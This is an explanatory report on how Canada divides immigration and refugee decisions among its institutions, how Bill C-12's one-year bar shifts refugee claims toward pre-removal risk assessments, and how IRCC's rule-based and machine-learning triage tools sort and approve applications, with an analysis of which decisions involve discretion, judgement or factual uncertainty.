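# Automated Tools in Canadian Immigration and Refugee Decisions, and Whether Some Decisions Should Stay Human-Only

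## Who decides immigration and refugee cases in Canada

Canada divides immigration and refugee decisions between a government department, an independent tribunal, a border agency and a court. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department, handles most applications, including those for visas, study and work permits, family sponsorship and permanent residence. The Immigration and Refugee Board (IRB), the tribunal, hears claims from people in Canada who fear persecution or serious harm in their own country. IRCC uses software to sort some applications and speed up approvals, and says that no tool refuses anyone. The IRB, by contrast, tells its members not to use artificial intelligence in deciding cases. Whether some decisions should stay human-only depends a good deal on what each decision involves, who makes it, and what a refused person can do next.

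### The institutions

IRCC officers are public servants who act for the immigration minister. An officer reads an application, applies the legal test for its stream (a category with its own test and procedure) and grants or refuses it, usually without meeting the applicant.

The IRB is separate from the department and is Canada's largest administrative tribunal, according to its *2024 to 2025 Departmental Results Report*. Its members decide cases independently of the minister, and can rule against the minister when the minister appears as a party. Two of its four divisions handle refugee cases. The Refugee Protection Division (RPD) hears claims first, and the Refugee Appeal Division (RAD) hears appeals from claimants and the minister. The Immigration Division reviews detention and decides whether certain people are inadmissible, for instance because of serious crimes. The Immigration Appeal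 Division (IAD) hears appeals against removal orders and refused family sponsorships.

The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) decides who may enter at airports and land crossings, and its officers receive refugee claims there. In many cases, they later supply evidence and arguments on refugee claims, detention and appeals, as the CBSA's *Evaluation of risk assessment and case prioritization across the immigration enforcement continuum* describes. They also carry out removals, which can involve obtaining travel documents, booking the journey and escorting the person.

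The last stage is the Federal Court, where someone who has lost before an officer or the IRB needs the court's permission, or "leave", before a judge will review the decision. The judge usually considers whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, but does not decide the application again. An applicant who wins normally gets a new decision by another officer or member, not a visa or refugee status.

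### The main streams

The Immigration and Refugee Protection Act and its regulations set the tests for all six streams in the table. In a pre-removal risk assessment (PRRA), an officer decides whether a person would be in danger if removed. The description of the procedure for refugee claims and PRRAs is based on *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) by Sean Rehaag, a law professor who directs the Refugee Law Lab at York University.

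| Stream | Who decides | What the applicant must show | Hearing | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa | IRCC officer | That they will leave when their stay ends and are not inadmissible | No, though an officer may interview | Federal Court, with leave |
| Study or work permit | IRCC officer, or a border officer in some cases | That they will leave when their stay ends; for study, a school's acceptance and enough money; for work, usually a qualifying job offer and the ability to do the job | No, though an officer may interview | Federal Court, with leave |
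| Spousal sponsorship | IRCC officer | That the relationship is genuine and the couple did not enter it mainly to gain immigration status | No, though an officer may interview | IAD appeal for overseas applications; Federal Court, with leave, for in-Canada ones |
| Humanitarian and compassionate (H&C) application | IRCC officer | That humanitarian and compassionate considerations, including the interests of any child directly affected, justify an exemption from the ordinary rules | No | Federal Court, with leave |
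| Refugee claim | RPD member | A well-founded fear of persecution on a ground such as religion or political opinion, or a risk of torture, death or cruel treatment | Yes, by default; the RPD cannot reject a claim without one | Usually a RAD appeal, then Federal Court, with leave; removal normally waits for both |
| PRRA | IRCC officer | The same dangers as in a refugee claim | Seldom; mainly where the result turns on credibility | Federal Court, with leave; removal can go ahead unless a judge stops it |

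The H&C application differs from the others because it asks for an exception and the officer has discretion, meaning a legal power to choose between outcomes when the law permits either. Under the statute, the officer may not apply the refugee test but must consider the hardship the applicant would face.

### Bill C-12 and the one-year bar

The pre-removal risk assessment (PRRA) began as a last check before removal, and Parliament added a second purpose in 2026. Originally, most applicants had already lost at a refugee hearing, and the officer looked for what had changed since.

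Under Bill C-12, the Strengthening Canada's Immigration System and Borders Act, which received royal assent on 26 March 2026, two kinds of refugee claim no longer go to the IRB (Government of Canada, *New immigration and asylum measures from Bill C-12*, 2026). One is a claim made more than a year after the person first entered Canada, counting only entries after 24 June 2020. The other is a claim from someone who crossed the land border from the United States between official ports of entry and waited more than 14 days to make the claim. Both rules apply retroactively to claims made on or after 3 June 2025.

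Leaving Canada and coming back does not restart the one-year period, and the statute has no exception for trauma, ignorance of the rules or a danger that arises later. Rehaag gives the example of a Nigerian engineering student who comes to terms with being gay while studying in Canada. In his final year, after the one-year period has ended, a cousin sees him entering a gay bar and tells the family, and he begins to receive threats that give him reason to fear return.

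The government wanted to ease the pressure of numbers and deter misuse. IRCC's *Bill C-12, Strengthening Canada’s Immigration System and Borders Act* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes people who use asylum to get around the ordinary immigration rules or prolong a temporary stay. This reasoning assumes that real refugees claim promptly. Rehaag tested that assumption on nearly 29,000 published decisions from 2006 to 2025, using AI tools to extract the facts and people to check them. Most claimants had claimed within a year, but roughly one in nine had not, and claims about gender or sexual orientation were markedly over-represented among the late ones. The proportion is not a forecast, because published decisions are only part of the caseload and a known deadline may lead some people to claim sooner. It does count against treating delay as a sign of a weak claim. A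 Senate committee recommended deleting the one-year bar, but the government declined.

People who miss the deadline can still apply for a PRRA, which covers the same dangers but offers fewer procedural protections. The PRRA becomes available only after a removal order, according to a law firm's note, Mondaq's *Canada Just Made It Harder To Seek Asylum* (2026). The applicant then has 15 days from notification to apply and another 15 to send evidence and arguments. Applying on time halts removal until IRCC decides. The officer normally decides from the documents and can hold a hearing only if the case meets certain conditions, chiefly that credibility will decide the outcome. The regulations also limit which issues the hearing can cover.

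If the officer refuses, the applicant cannot appeal to the RAD. The Federal Court will look only at whether the refusal was reasonable, and the CBSA can remove the person while the court considers the case, so for many applicants the officer's decision will be final. Parliament had already required PRRA hearings for people who previously sought asylum in a country that shares information with Canada, unless the officer can approve them without one. Bill C-12 did not extend that rule to late claimants. IRCC does not publish PRRA decisions, whereas tens of thousands of refugee decisions are open to researchers.

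The change affected people whose claims were already pending. Soon after royal assent, IRCC began sending letters to about 30,000 claimants whose claims now looked ineligible. They had 21 days to answer with new evidence or an explanation, according to Business Standard's *Canada to 30,000 asylum seekers* (2026), which relays reporting by CBC News. "These are not deportation letters," IRCC told CBC, though it added that removal proceedings could follow if the answer did not satisfy officials. Lida Berenjian, a Toronto immigration lawyer, described letters going to some members of a family but not others.

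New regulations for claims that remain eligible took effect on 3 November 2026, and IRCC's *Canada modernizes the asylum system to support timely decisions* (2026) sets out the steps. A person inside Canada first answers questions in an online portal, then makes the claim formally at an appointment with an officer. If the claim is eligible, the person has 60 days to complete the application and can request one 30-day extension. IRCC and its security partners must review the file within a time limit before it goes to the IRB.

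That last step reverses the earlier order. The department used to check for credibility, misrepresentation and criminality after referral, and the Board sometimes scheduled hearings before those checks were complete, as the government explained when it published the draft *Regulations Amending the Immigration and Refugee Protection Regulations (Asylum System Reform)* in the Canada Gazette (2026). Officials now review the file before the tribunal receives it, but an IRB member still decides the claim.

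The regulations also exempt two groups from the one-year bar: unaccompanied minors and people who register their intention to claim within the first year, according to Business Today's *Canada updates refugee rules, introduces new application process for asylum seekers*. Neither exemption would help the student in Rehaag's example. On 12 November IRCC updated its staff instructions on PRRA intake and oral hearings. IRCC's *New and updated instructions on designated representatives and the PRRA bar* (2026) also announced guidance on appointing representatives for minors and vulnerable people during a PRRA.

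### The backlog

According to the Canada Gazette, refugee claims rose from about 64,000 in 2019 to about 173,000 in 2024, then fell to 115,000 in 2025. Funding did not keep pace, and Rehaag notes that in the 2024–25 fiscal year the Refugee Protection Division had money to finish 85,000 claims, less than half the number it received. About 70,000 claims were awaiting a decision at the Immigration and Refugee Board when 2022 ended, and three years later the number was almost 300,000.

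The number of pending claims has since fallen by about 16 per cent, from a peak of 299,855 in December 2025 to 252,387 in September 2026, according to the IRB's monthly figures. New referrals dropped from 5,884 in March to 2,662 in April, the first full month after Bill C-12 became law, and have stayed near that level. Over the same months, the Board began closing many more files, reaching a high of 13,047 in June.

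However, the IRB can close a file without deciding the claim. Between January and September 2026 it finalized 82,358 claims. Members accepted 30,578 and rejected 11,983, and another 4,545 were abandoned. The remaining 35,252, about 43 per cent, are listed as "withdrawn and other", and the Board's table gives no reasons for them. Some may be claims that the new bars made ineligible. If so, part of the improvement reflects work transferred to IRCC, because people who move to a PRRA leave the IRB's count and IRCC handles their cases.

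Even at September's rate of 9,033 a month, and with no new claims, the RPD would need more than two years to clear its backlog. The RAD's backlog grew from 4,720 appeals in December to 6,384 in September. The IRB's temporary funding for more first-level asylum decisions ends in fiscal year 2027–28.

IRCC's queue is several times longer, though it covers every kind of application. CIC News' *IRCC’s application inventory exceeded 1.5 million in May 2026, department data shows* (2026) reports 159,765 family sponsorship applications, 40 per cent of them still "waiting for space" and not yet in processing. The size of these queues is the main practical reason for using software.

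### Three kinds of software

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person writes in advance to put applications with a certain feature in a certain group. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone who has the rule can trace why. IRCC has used such rules for triage, sorting applications by expected complexity or risk before an officer decides them. In an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the government's scored questionnaire for automated systems, IRCC (2023) described triage tools that ran entirely on rules its staff had written from the eligibility and admissibility criteria.

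Developers train a machine-learning model on past cases and their recorded outcomes. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible, and the model then scores new cases. Nobody writes the pattern it uses by hand, and that pattern may be hard to put into words. IRCC has used a machine-learning tool to triage visitor visa and study permit applications, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* explains that some of the department's models also approve an applicant's eligibility, and that an officer assesses the application when a model does not.

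A large language model is a machine-learning model trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. By predicting repeatedly, it can write a letter, translate a document or summarize a file, and the prose is fluent whether or not the content is true. IRCC has given its employees access to ChatGPT and Copilot to draft emails, translate and prepare presentations, according to a parliamentary record on openparliament.ca (2024).

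### Why the question matters now

Bill C-12 moves decisions about whether people would be in danger if sent home from a tribunal that keeps AI out of adjudication to IRCC, which uses automated tools in much of its other work. This is not evidence that IRCC uses AI in PRRAs. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists, among other tools, one that gathers application details into a spreadsheet for officers and another that helps risk units detect fraud. Neither decides whether anyone would be safe at home. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* also has a category of experimental uses that the department does not currently aim to adopt, because of their risk and complexity.

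But the IRB's rule applies only to the IRB. It does not cover late claimants whose same fear of return is assessed by an officer, in a separate stream with fewer chances to correct a mistake. If there is a good reason to keep AI out of such a decision, it should depend on the kind of decision, not on which body makes it. Should only people make decisions that rest on discretion or on facts nobody can verify?

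## Discretion, judgement and uncertainty are different things

Critics of automation often call the whole immigration system discretionary. In *Bots at the Gate*, a University of Toronto human rights analysis, Molnar and Gill (2018) warned of high-risk experiments "within an already highly discretionary system". For example, the government had asked companies about an "Artificial Intelligence Solution" for immigration decisions, including H&C applications and PRRAs. But these two decisions are hard for different reasons. An H&C officer may have two lawful answers to choose from, while a PRRA officer has to work out whether someone would be in danger. An argument for keeping software out of one may not apply to the other.

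When people call a decision "discretion-heavy", they may mean any of three things. The first is discretion, a legal power to choose, such as the one an H&C officer has. The second is evaluative judgement, which means applying a vague legal standard to known facts, where reasonable people may differ. The third is factual uncertainty, which is doubt about what happened or will happen that the available evidence does not settle.

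One way to tell the three apart is to imagine an officer who knows every fact, past and future. This officer has no factual uncertainty but may still need judgement to decide whether a year of harassment amounts to persecution. An exact definition of persecution would remove that need. If the officer could still lawfully answer yes or no, the officer would have discretion.

The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Kanthasamy v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2015), dealt with a teenager whom officials had refused three times, each time for a different kind of reason. Jeyakannan Kanthasamy, a Tamil from northern Sri Lanka, came to Canada at 16 after the army and police had detained and questioned him. The IRB rejected his refugee claim because it found as fact that conditions for Tamils had improved and predicted that someone with his profile would not be at risk. A PRRA officer then believed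 him and accepted that young Tamils faced discrimination and harassment, but judged that such treatment did not meet the standard for persecution. He also lost his H&C application, which the officer had discretion to grant.

### Discretion under section 25

Section 25 of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001) requires the minister, in practice an IRCC officer, to examine a request from someone in Canada who applies for permanent residence without meeting the ordinary requirements. The officer then "may grant" status or an exemption if the officer thinks humanitarian and compassionate considerations justify it.

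The power has fixed limits. It is not available to people who are inadmissible on certain grounds, such as security, and an applicant must pay the fee and cannot have another request pending. As the section stood on 17 March 2026, nine days before Bill C-12 became law, the minister also could not examine a request while the applicant had a refugee claim before the IRB, or a PRRA under way after an ineligible claim. A clerk or a simple program could check most of these conditions, but they only determine who may make a request, not whether it should succeed.

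Parliament created this kind of power because general rules cannot fit every life. In 1970 Janet Scott, the first chair of the old Immigration Appeal Board, described the facts that call for relief as those that would give a reasonable person "a desire to relieve the misfortunes of another". The Supreme Court of Canada returned to her description in *Kanthasamy*. In their textbook chapter *Applications Made on Humanitarian and Compassionate Grounds*, Liew and Galloway contrast weighing the reasons for admitting someone with merely applying the rules. IRCC's *Humanitarian and compassionate consideration* describes the purpose in much the same way, referring to "deserving cases not covered by the legislation".

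In *Kanthasamy*, a five-judge majority held that the officer assessing his humanitarian and compassionate application had wrongly treated guidance as a test. Departmental guidelines referred to "unusual and undeserved or disproportionate hardship", and the officer checked each part of his situation against those words separately. The majority held that she should have weighed his youth, his mental health and the discrimination he was likely to face together. She could use the adjectives to help her think about hardship, but not to limit what she considered. IRCC has since told officers in its *Humanitarian and compassionate assessment* that there is no hardship "test", although hardship remains an important consideration.

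Two judges dissented. They agreed that an officer must look at the evidence as a whole, but thought this officer had done so. They would have asked whether "decent, fair-minded Canadians would find it simply unacceptable" to refuse. Kanthasamy first applied for relief one day before he turned 18. The majority held that his being a child should have affected how the officer saw the rest of the file, while the dissenters saw a teenager on the verge of adulthood who would be returning to his immediate family. Nobody disputed his date of birth, and more evidence about it would not have resolved the disagreement.

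Much of that disagreement was evaluative, because "justified" is a vague word and an H&C decision nearly always involves judgement. The decision was also discretionary. Even after finding the refusal unreasonable, the majority did not order IRCC to let him stay. It sent the application back for someone to reconsider, and a second refusal on better reasoning could have been lawful.

### Judging whether a visitor will leave

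An officer has no such choice about a visitor visa. Under section 179 of the Government of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Regulations* (2002), an officer "shall issue" the visa if the examination establishes that the applicant meets the listed requirements. One of them is that the person "will leave Canada" by the end of the authorized stay. An officer who is satisfied on every point cannot refuse the visa on the ground that Canada already has enough tourists.

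Read literally, "will leave" refers to a future fact, which the all-knowing officer could settle without judgement. Real officers have to rely on vaguer questions. IRCC's staff instructions, *Temporary residents*, tell them to consider whether ties to the home country are "sufficiently strong", whether the travel plans are well thought out or frivolous, and whether the length of the visit is reasonable. Officers may know the applicant's salary, the value of the house and where every relative lives, and still have to decide whether the ties are strong enough. Even strong ties may not be sufficient, since IRCC also tells officers to consider whether economic or political conditions at home make the family's long-term prospects unstable.

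A Federal Court judgment (2026) shows that the answer can remain open even when the facts are known. Mohammadmahdi Shaterhosseini, an Iranian citizen, wanted to visit his common-law spouse and their children in Vancouver. He listed his parents and four siblings in Iran and also relied on his job there. The officer decided that he had no significant family ties outside Canada and refused him. Justice Ngo upheld the refusal because the officer was entitled to think that having his immediate family in Canada might make him less motivated to leave. It was clear where his relatives lived, but another officer could have decided that six close relatives and a job were good reason to expect him to return, and would then have had a duty to issue the visa if he met the other requirements.

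### Finding the facts of a refugee claim

Refugee status is an entitlement. Under section 107 of the *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act*, the Refugee Protection Division "shall accept" a claim if it determines that the claimant is a refugee or a person in need of protection, and must otherwise reject it. A member who thinks a claimant meets the definition cannot reject the claim because numbers are high that year or because the claimant seems unlikely to find work.

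The definition still contains vague terms. Section 96 of the Act requires a "well-founded fear of persecution", and Kanthasamy's PRRA depended on the meaning of persecution. In other claims, the term is easy to apply. If a claimant says police tortured them for supporting the opposition, that would clearly be persecution, and the member has to decide whether it happened and whether the claimant would be in danger now. How likely the danger must be is a separate legal question.

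Refugee claimants often lack documents. A family leaving in a hurry may not collect its papers, officers who beat a prisoner do not usually give the prisoner a record of it, and a claimant may fear the government that issues passports. In the 2001 bill text of section 106, the Parliament of Canada required members to consider whether a claimant has acceptable identity documents and, if not, whether the claimant has a reasonable explanation or took reasonable steps to get them.

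Many claims then rest on testimony, which may reach the member through an interpreter. A word for "cousin" in one language may also mean "brother", and a date converted from another calendar can be off by a year. If one interpreter makes such a mistake and a later one does not, the claimant appears to have changed the story. The member may hear only the English or French and be unable to tell where the discrepancy arose.

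Trauma makes memory harder to assess. Someone may recall a blow or a smell vividly but forget the order of events around it. They may also avoid talking about the worst part until they trust the listener, so an important detail comes out late. A person inventing a story can produce the same gaps and late additions.

Contradictions may be weak evidence that a claimant is untruthful. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of truthful claimants and 80 per cent of untruthful ones contradict themselves about a date. A member starts by giving a claimant a 50 per cent chance of being truthful. After hearing such a contradiction, the member should lower that estimate only to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43 per cent. If trauma and poor interpretation raise the truthful group's rate to 80 per cent as well, the contradiction should not change the estimate at all. The real percentages are hard to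 find because a researcher would first need to know which claimants had told the truth.

Expert evidence helps with some of this. Kanthasamy had a psychologist's report diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder. The officer accepted the diagnosis but complained that the report rested mainly on hearsay. The Supreme Court of Canada considered this complaint unrealistic, since psychologists rarely witness the events that lead patients to see them. The psychologist could still describe Kanthasamy's condition and the likely effect of sending him back. But an expert who depends on a patient's account cannot independently confirm everything in it.

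Conditions in the claimant's country may change while the claimant waits. A government can fall, or a ceasefire can hold for a year and then collapse. The backlog makes this worse, because a member must assess the current danger, perhaps long after the person fled. In Kanthasamy's claim, the finding that conditions in Sri Lanka had improved for Tamils mattered as much as anything he said about his own past.

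Officials seldom learn whether they decided a refugee claim correctly. If Canada accepts a claimant who then stays, nobody sees what would have happened at home. If Canada removes a claimant and hears nothing more, the person could be safe, in hiding or dead. Even a known outcome would not prove the decision right or wrong, because a person can face a serious risk and escape harm by luck. With visitor visas, officials can see whether a visitor left on time, which gives them some evidence for later decisions.

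### Four invented files

The four files below are invented, and the same people will return as the arguments develop.

File A belongs to a 63-year-old woman who has visited her daughter in Calgary five times and left on time after every visit. Her visa has expired and she wants another. Since her last trip she has retired and her husband has died, so she has fewer ties at home, but she also has a long record of going back. In a letter to the department, the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA, 2025) complained that officers refuse applicants for weak ties even when those applicants have held a Canadian visa before and have a proven record of returning. An officer could make that mistake with file A. CILA speaks for lawyers who represent applicants and gave no figures, so we cannot tell from its letter how common such refusals are.

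The family in file B has lived in Winnipeg for nine years, the last six without legal status. Both parents work. Their daughter is 14 and arrived at five, and their seven-year-old son is a Canadian citizen. They have never claimed to be refugees, and they ask for H&C relief so that they can apply for permanent residence without leaving Canada. Pay slips, leases and school reports prove most of what they say. IRCC still instructs the officer to find the facts on the civil standard, which means deciding whether something is more likely true than not. The officer may be unsure how the daughter would manage in a school that teaches in a language she can barely read. It is harder to decide how to treat a family that put down roots by breaking the rules for six years.

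In file C, a man claims refugee protection. He says police held him for three days and beat him for carrying messages for an opposition organizer. He has a passport and a letter from his brother, but no arrest record or medical report. If his account is true and the police still want him, he is very probably a refugee. The member has to decide whether to believe him, which includes judging whether his explanations for any gaps are reasonable.

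The claimant in file D belongs to a religious minority whose members her government imprisons. Her identity card records her religion, and several independent organizations have documented recent arrests across the country. The police have never arrested her, but she does not need to prove past persecution to show what she would face. The card could be a forgery, and the government could change its policy next month. Those doubts are much smaller than the ones in file C, and the member can investigate them.

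| File | Discretion | Evaluative judgement | Factual uncertainty | What a wrong refusal could mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: visitor visa | None | Moderate | Low to moderate | A missed visit |
| B: H&C relief | High | High | Low to moderate | Removal of a settled family |
| C: claim resting on testimony | None | Moderate | High | Return to torture or death |
| D: claim from a documented group | None | Low | Low | Return to imprisonment or worse |

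These ratings are rough, and a reader could reasonably change one or two of them slightly. Even so, file D combines a grave decision with fairly certain facts, while file A, the least serious of the four, still calls for judgement. If the reason for a human-only rule in file C is that nobody can verify the testimony, such a rule in file D needs a different reason, perhaps the seriousness of the result. Arguments about mercy, or about who should have authority to make exceptions, apply mainly to file B.

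In Files C and D, both claimants are also assumed to have passed an earlier check. Each arrived by air and claimed within a year of first entering Canada, so the one-year bar does not apply. If either had waited 13 months, an officer would have compared two dates, with no discretion, almost no judgement and usually little doubt about the facts, but the claimant would have lost the right to an IRB decision. Section 100 of the Act puts the burden of proving eligibility on the claimant.

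### Credibility and official latitude

A refugee lawyer might find these distinctions too neat, because being free to believe or disbelieve someone, with little interference from others, looks very much like a power to choose. The member deciding file C formally has no discretion, but can end the claim by disbelieving the claimant. The claimant can usually appeal to the RAD, but after that he depends on a judge who will not decide the claim afresh. The Federal Court explained in Shaterhosseini's case that it must defer to an official's assessment of the evidence unless the applicant can show a mistake on a key point. A PRRA applicant cannot appeal to the RAD at all.

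But the power to make a final decision doesn't always include a free choice. In a hockey game without video review, the linesman's offside call stands even if he got it wrong, but the rules don't let him call a player offside just because he wants to. Similarly, a member who believes the man in file C and rejects him anyway, perhaps to discourage other claims, has broken the law even if nobody can prove it. The officer in file B, by contrast, could accept every hardship the family describes, weigh it all properly and still lawfully refuse.

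The remedies differ as well. A hospital record from the week of the beating could settle much of file C, but another hundred pages of school reports would do little to settle file B. For visitors like the woman in file A, CILA suggested letting a relative post a bond that the government would hold until the visitor left. A bond would give the woman another reason to go home, and the decision would depend less on an officer's opinion of her ties.

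Courts also do not always allow officers the most latitude where the statute gives them the most discretion. The Supreme Court set aside the refusal of Kanthasamy's application, which was made under a provision that uses the word "may", and the Federal Court upheld the refusal of Shaterhosseini's, which was made under one that uses "shall". These two cases are counterexamples and cannot establish a pattern.

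The lawyer is still right about how this looks from outside. A record that contains only the word "rejected" is the same whether the member caught a lie, misunderstood a frightened witness or did not want to say yes. Written reasons can sometimes separate these possibilities. Kanthasamy's PRRA officer found him credible, so we know she rejected his application over the meaning of persecution.

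## How the immigration department's automated tools work

IRCC's first machine-learning tool for processing applications sorts those for visitor visas, so it would sort the application of the woman in file A before an officer assessed her case. The pilot began in April 2018 for online applications from China and in August 2018 for those from India, according to *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC*, a set of talk slides (Laferrière and McPherson, 2019). In January 2022, IRCC announced that it would use the system for every visitor visa application from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

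The department divides each decision into eligibility and admissibility. Eligibility is whether applicants meet the requirements of their application stream, including, for visitors, whether they will leave on time. Admissibility covers matters such as crime and security. The software can approve eligibility but not refuse it, so for some visitors no person has to judge whether their ties to home are strong enough. An officer still checks admissibility and makes the final decision.

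### Turning old decisions into rules

The model is trained on applications that officers have already decided. According to *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a law thesis that draws on internal records from access-to-information requests, the training data covered about three years of decisions on applicants from China. Each application is labelled with the officer's approval or refusal, which is the outcome the model learns to predict.

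Analysts choose which data fields the software may use. These fields must be relevant and reliable, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a summary of internal IRCC files by the law firm Meurrens Law. IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* (2020) states that the pilot used data only from the application form and IRCC's existing systems. The software then tests millions of combinations of these fields to find those consistently associated with approval or refusal.

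The result is a decision tree, a series of either-or questions that divides applications into smaller and smaller groups. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 old applications, officers approved 8,000. The software picks the question that best separates the approvals from the refusals. In this example, the question is whether the applicant has held a Canadian visa in the past ten years. Officers approved 98 per cent of the 4,000 people who had, and 68 per cent of the 6,000 who had not. The software then divides each group again. Of the 4,000 people who had held a visa, 3,500 had no adverse information on file, and officers approved 3,475 of them, or 99.3 per cent.

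Anyone can read that last group as an if-then rule: if the applicant has held a visa in the past ten years and the file contains no adverse information, approve eligibility. Each application fits exactly one final group. Tao found that IRCC set an overall threshold for the real system, under which officers must have approved 99 per cent of the past files that meet its rules for approving eligibility. The invented rule would meet that threshold, but it would also approve the 25 people in the group whom officers had refused. The percentage measures how often the rules agree with earlier officers, so it cannot show whether those officers were right. Any bias in their decisions can pass into the rules.

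The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the model in 2018. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares that review and IRCC's Algorithmic Impact Assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The council's reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency but recommended experiments with more complex models, including neural networks. IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

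The reviewers also discussed a problem with the training data, which contained relatively few refusals. If officers approve 90 of every 100 applicants, a model that approves everyone is right 90 per cent of the time but useless for finding difficult cases. Under-sampling helps by leaving out some approvals, so that refusals count for more. But the model then learns from an artificial mix, so somebody has to check its approval rates against files in the normal proportions.

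The review is a limited check on the system. It predates the 2019 federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that it does not cover everything in the directive. According to Tao, IRCC did not publish the review until January 2025. The impact assessment had been on the Open Government Portal since January 2022.

IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes four groups that review the rules before the department uses them, whether staff or software produced them. Lawyers check the rules against the Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the statute, and policy experts check them against federal guidance. Migration officers assess whether the rules fit the program, and data analysts assess whether they group applications sensibly. IRCC says the system does not create or use new rules on its own.

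In 2019, however, Laferrière and McPherson described a machine that was "automatically adjusting the factors" in response to data on visitors who had not complied. IRCC may have changed the system since then, or the slides may have simplified it. The National Research Council endorsed retraining the model every three months. According to IRCC's current account, staff would have to approve any new rules that retraining produced.

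### From application to decision

The system first checks a new application against rules that officers wrote. According to Meurrens Law, IRCC's Beijing office wrote the rules for China, which send complex cases to an officer for ordinary processing. Laferrière and McPherson show in a flow chart that these rules filtered out 38 per cent of online applications from China during the pilot. The other 62 per cent went on to the rules from the decision tree.

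Those rules sorted the remaining applications into three tiers. About 40 per cent of all online applications from China were low complexity (Tier 1), 11 per cent were medium (Tier 2) and 12 per cent were high (Tier 3), with a small discrepancy from rounding. The records Tao obtained mention five rules for recognizing Tier 1 applications and 159 for Tiers 2 and 3. IRCC built Tier 3 around a past refusal rate of 40 per cent, at which most applicants would still succeed.

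The software approves the eligibility of Tier 1 applicants, except for a sample of about 10 per cent that IRCC sends for full human review to check that the system works. Officers assess the eligibility of everyone in Tiers 2 and 3. An officer then checks the admissibility of every applicant and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn an automatic approval, for instance after finding information that casts doubt on it.

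The woman in file A might do well under this system. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, cites applications from certain people approved to visit Canada in the past ten years as an example of non-complex applications. If the software put her in Tier 1, an officer would check for security and criminal concerns and could then issue the visa without anyone needing to weigh her retirement and her husband's death against her five on-time departures.

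But one of the rules might treat a change in employment or marital status as a reason for a closer look. She could also be in the 10 per cent sample. An officer would then assess her ties from the beginning and might give too little weight to her record, the mistake CILA complained about. IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, so she could not check in advance which route her application would take. Das and colleagues found people on Reddit trying to work out such things from one another's results, including whether an American visa would speed up a Canadian one.

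Officers do not see the rules or the software's analysis either, according to the impact assessment that Das and colleagues examined. Tao points out that officers who have to assess eligibility can still infer that the software probably did not approve it. The sample makes this inference only slightly less reliable, because with the pilot's proportions, about one in sixteen files awaiting a full review would be Tier 1. To address this, IRCC trains officers not to treat the absence of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, according to its February 2026 briefing note for the minister.

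### Couples, permits and travel authorizations

By Tao's count in 2025, IRCC had published 11 of the federal government's 26 Algorithmic Impact Assessments. The table below is based on the Government of Canada's list of IRCC tools as of June 2026. The dates come from IRCC's February 2026 note, Tao and Meurrens Law.

| Stream | What the software can do | Source of the rules | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
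| Visitor visa, from abroad | Approve eligibility; sort the rest | Staff and machine learning | 2018; worldwide in 2022 |
| Visitor record (a longer stay for someone already in Canada) | Approve eligibility; sort the rest | Staff and machine learning | October 2022 |
| Spouse or partner, in Canada | Approve eligibility of both partners | Staff and machine learning | Spring 2021 |
| Spouse or partner, overseas | Approve eligibility of both partners; sort the rest | Staff and machine learning | May 2024 |
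| Work permit extension or post-graduation permit | Approve eligibility; sort the rest | Staff | Assessment published September 2023 |
| International Experience Canada work permit | Approve eligibility | Staff | Late 2023 |
| Study permit | Sort only | Staff | No date listed |
| Private refugee sponsorship | Approve the sponsor's part; sort both parts | Staff | Assessment published December 2022 |
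| Emergency travel from Ukraine | Approve the whole application | Staff | Assessment published January 2023 |
| Electronic travel authorization | Approve the whole application | Staff | 2015 |
| H&C application, PRRA, refugee claim | Nothing listed | None | None |

An automatic approval for a couple settles whether their relationship is genuine, which an officer would otherwise judge, perhaps after an interview. In a pilot from April to October 2021, seven rules sorted in-Canada applications into a "green bin" for simple cases and a "standard bin" for complex ones. According to Meurrens Law, the model produced reports to help officers decide eligibility, and IRCC deleted the reports after use.

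The department has treated the spousal tool as one of its riskier uses of automation. Tao quotes an internal governance document that calls for closer oversight of the tool because it can approve eligibility instantly, without an officer's review. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a written answer to a parliamentary question, lists the in-Canada spousal system as using artificial intelligence. This is consistent with the department's claim that its tools apply fixed if-then rules, because machine learning helps find the rules and ordinary software then applies them.

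The permit tools are simpler. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes staff-written rules for post-graduation and other in-Canada work permits. For study permits, the software only sorts applications. IRCC's example of a less complex application is one from an applicant under 21 who has sent every required document and has no adverse information on file. *Canadian Lawyer* had reported that IRCC used machine learning to sort study permit applications, but the June 2026 list mentions only officer-written rules.

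Automation goes furthest with electronic travel authorizations, which people from many visa-exempt countries need before flying to Canada. Software alone can make the final decision to approve one. IRCC's assurance that officers make the final decision applies to visitor visas and some other streams, but not to these approvals. IRCC (2025) explains in a briefing for an incoming minister that the authorization presumes travellers are genuine in their intent, whereas the visa process assesses it. This makes approval easier to automate, because no officer has to consider whether someone's family ties or job will bring them home.

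### Refugee, H&C and PRRA cases

IRCC uses software in one refugee program, private sponsorship, in which a group in Canada commits to supporting a refugee who is still abroad. The software can approve the sponsor's part of a routine application and assign both the sponsor's and the refugee's parts to officers, but an officer decides whether the refugee is eligible and admissible.

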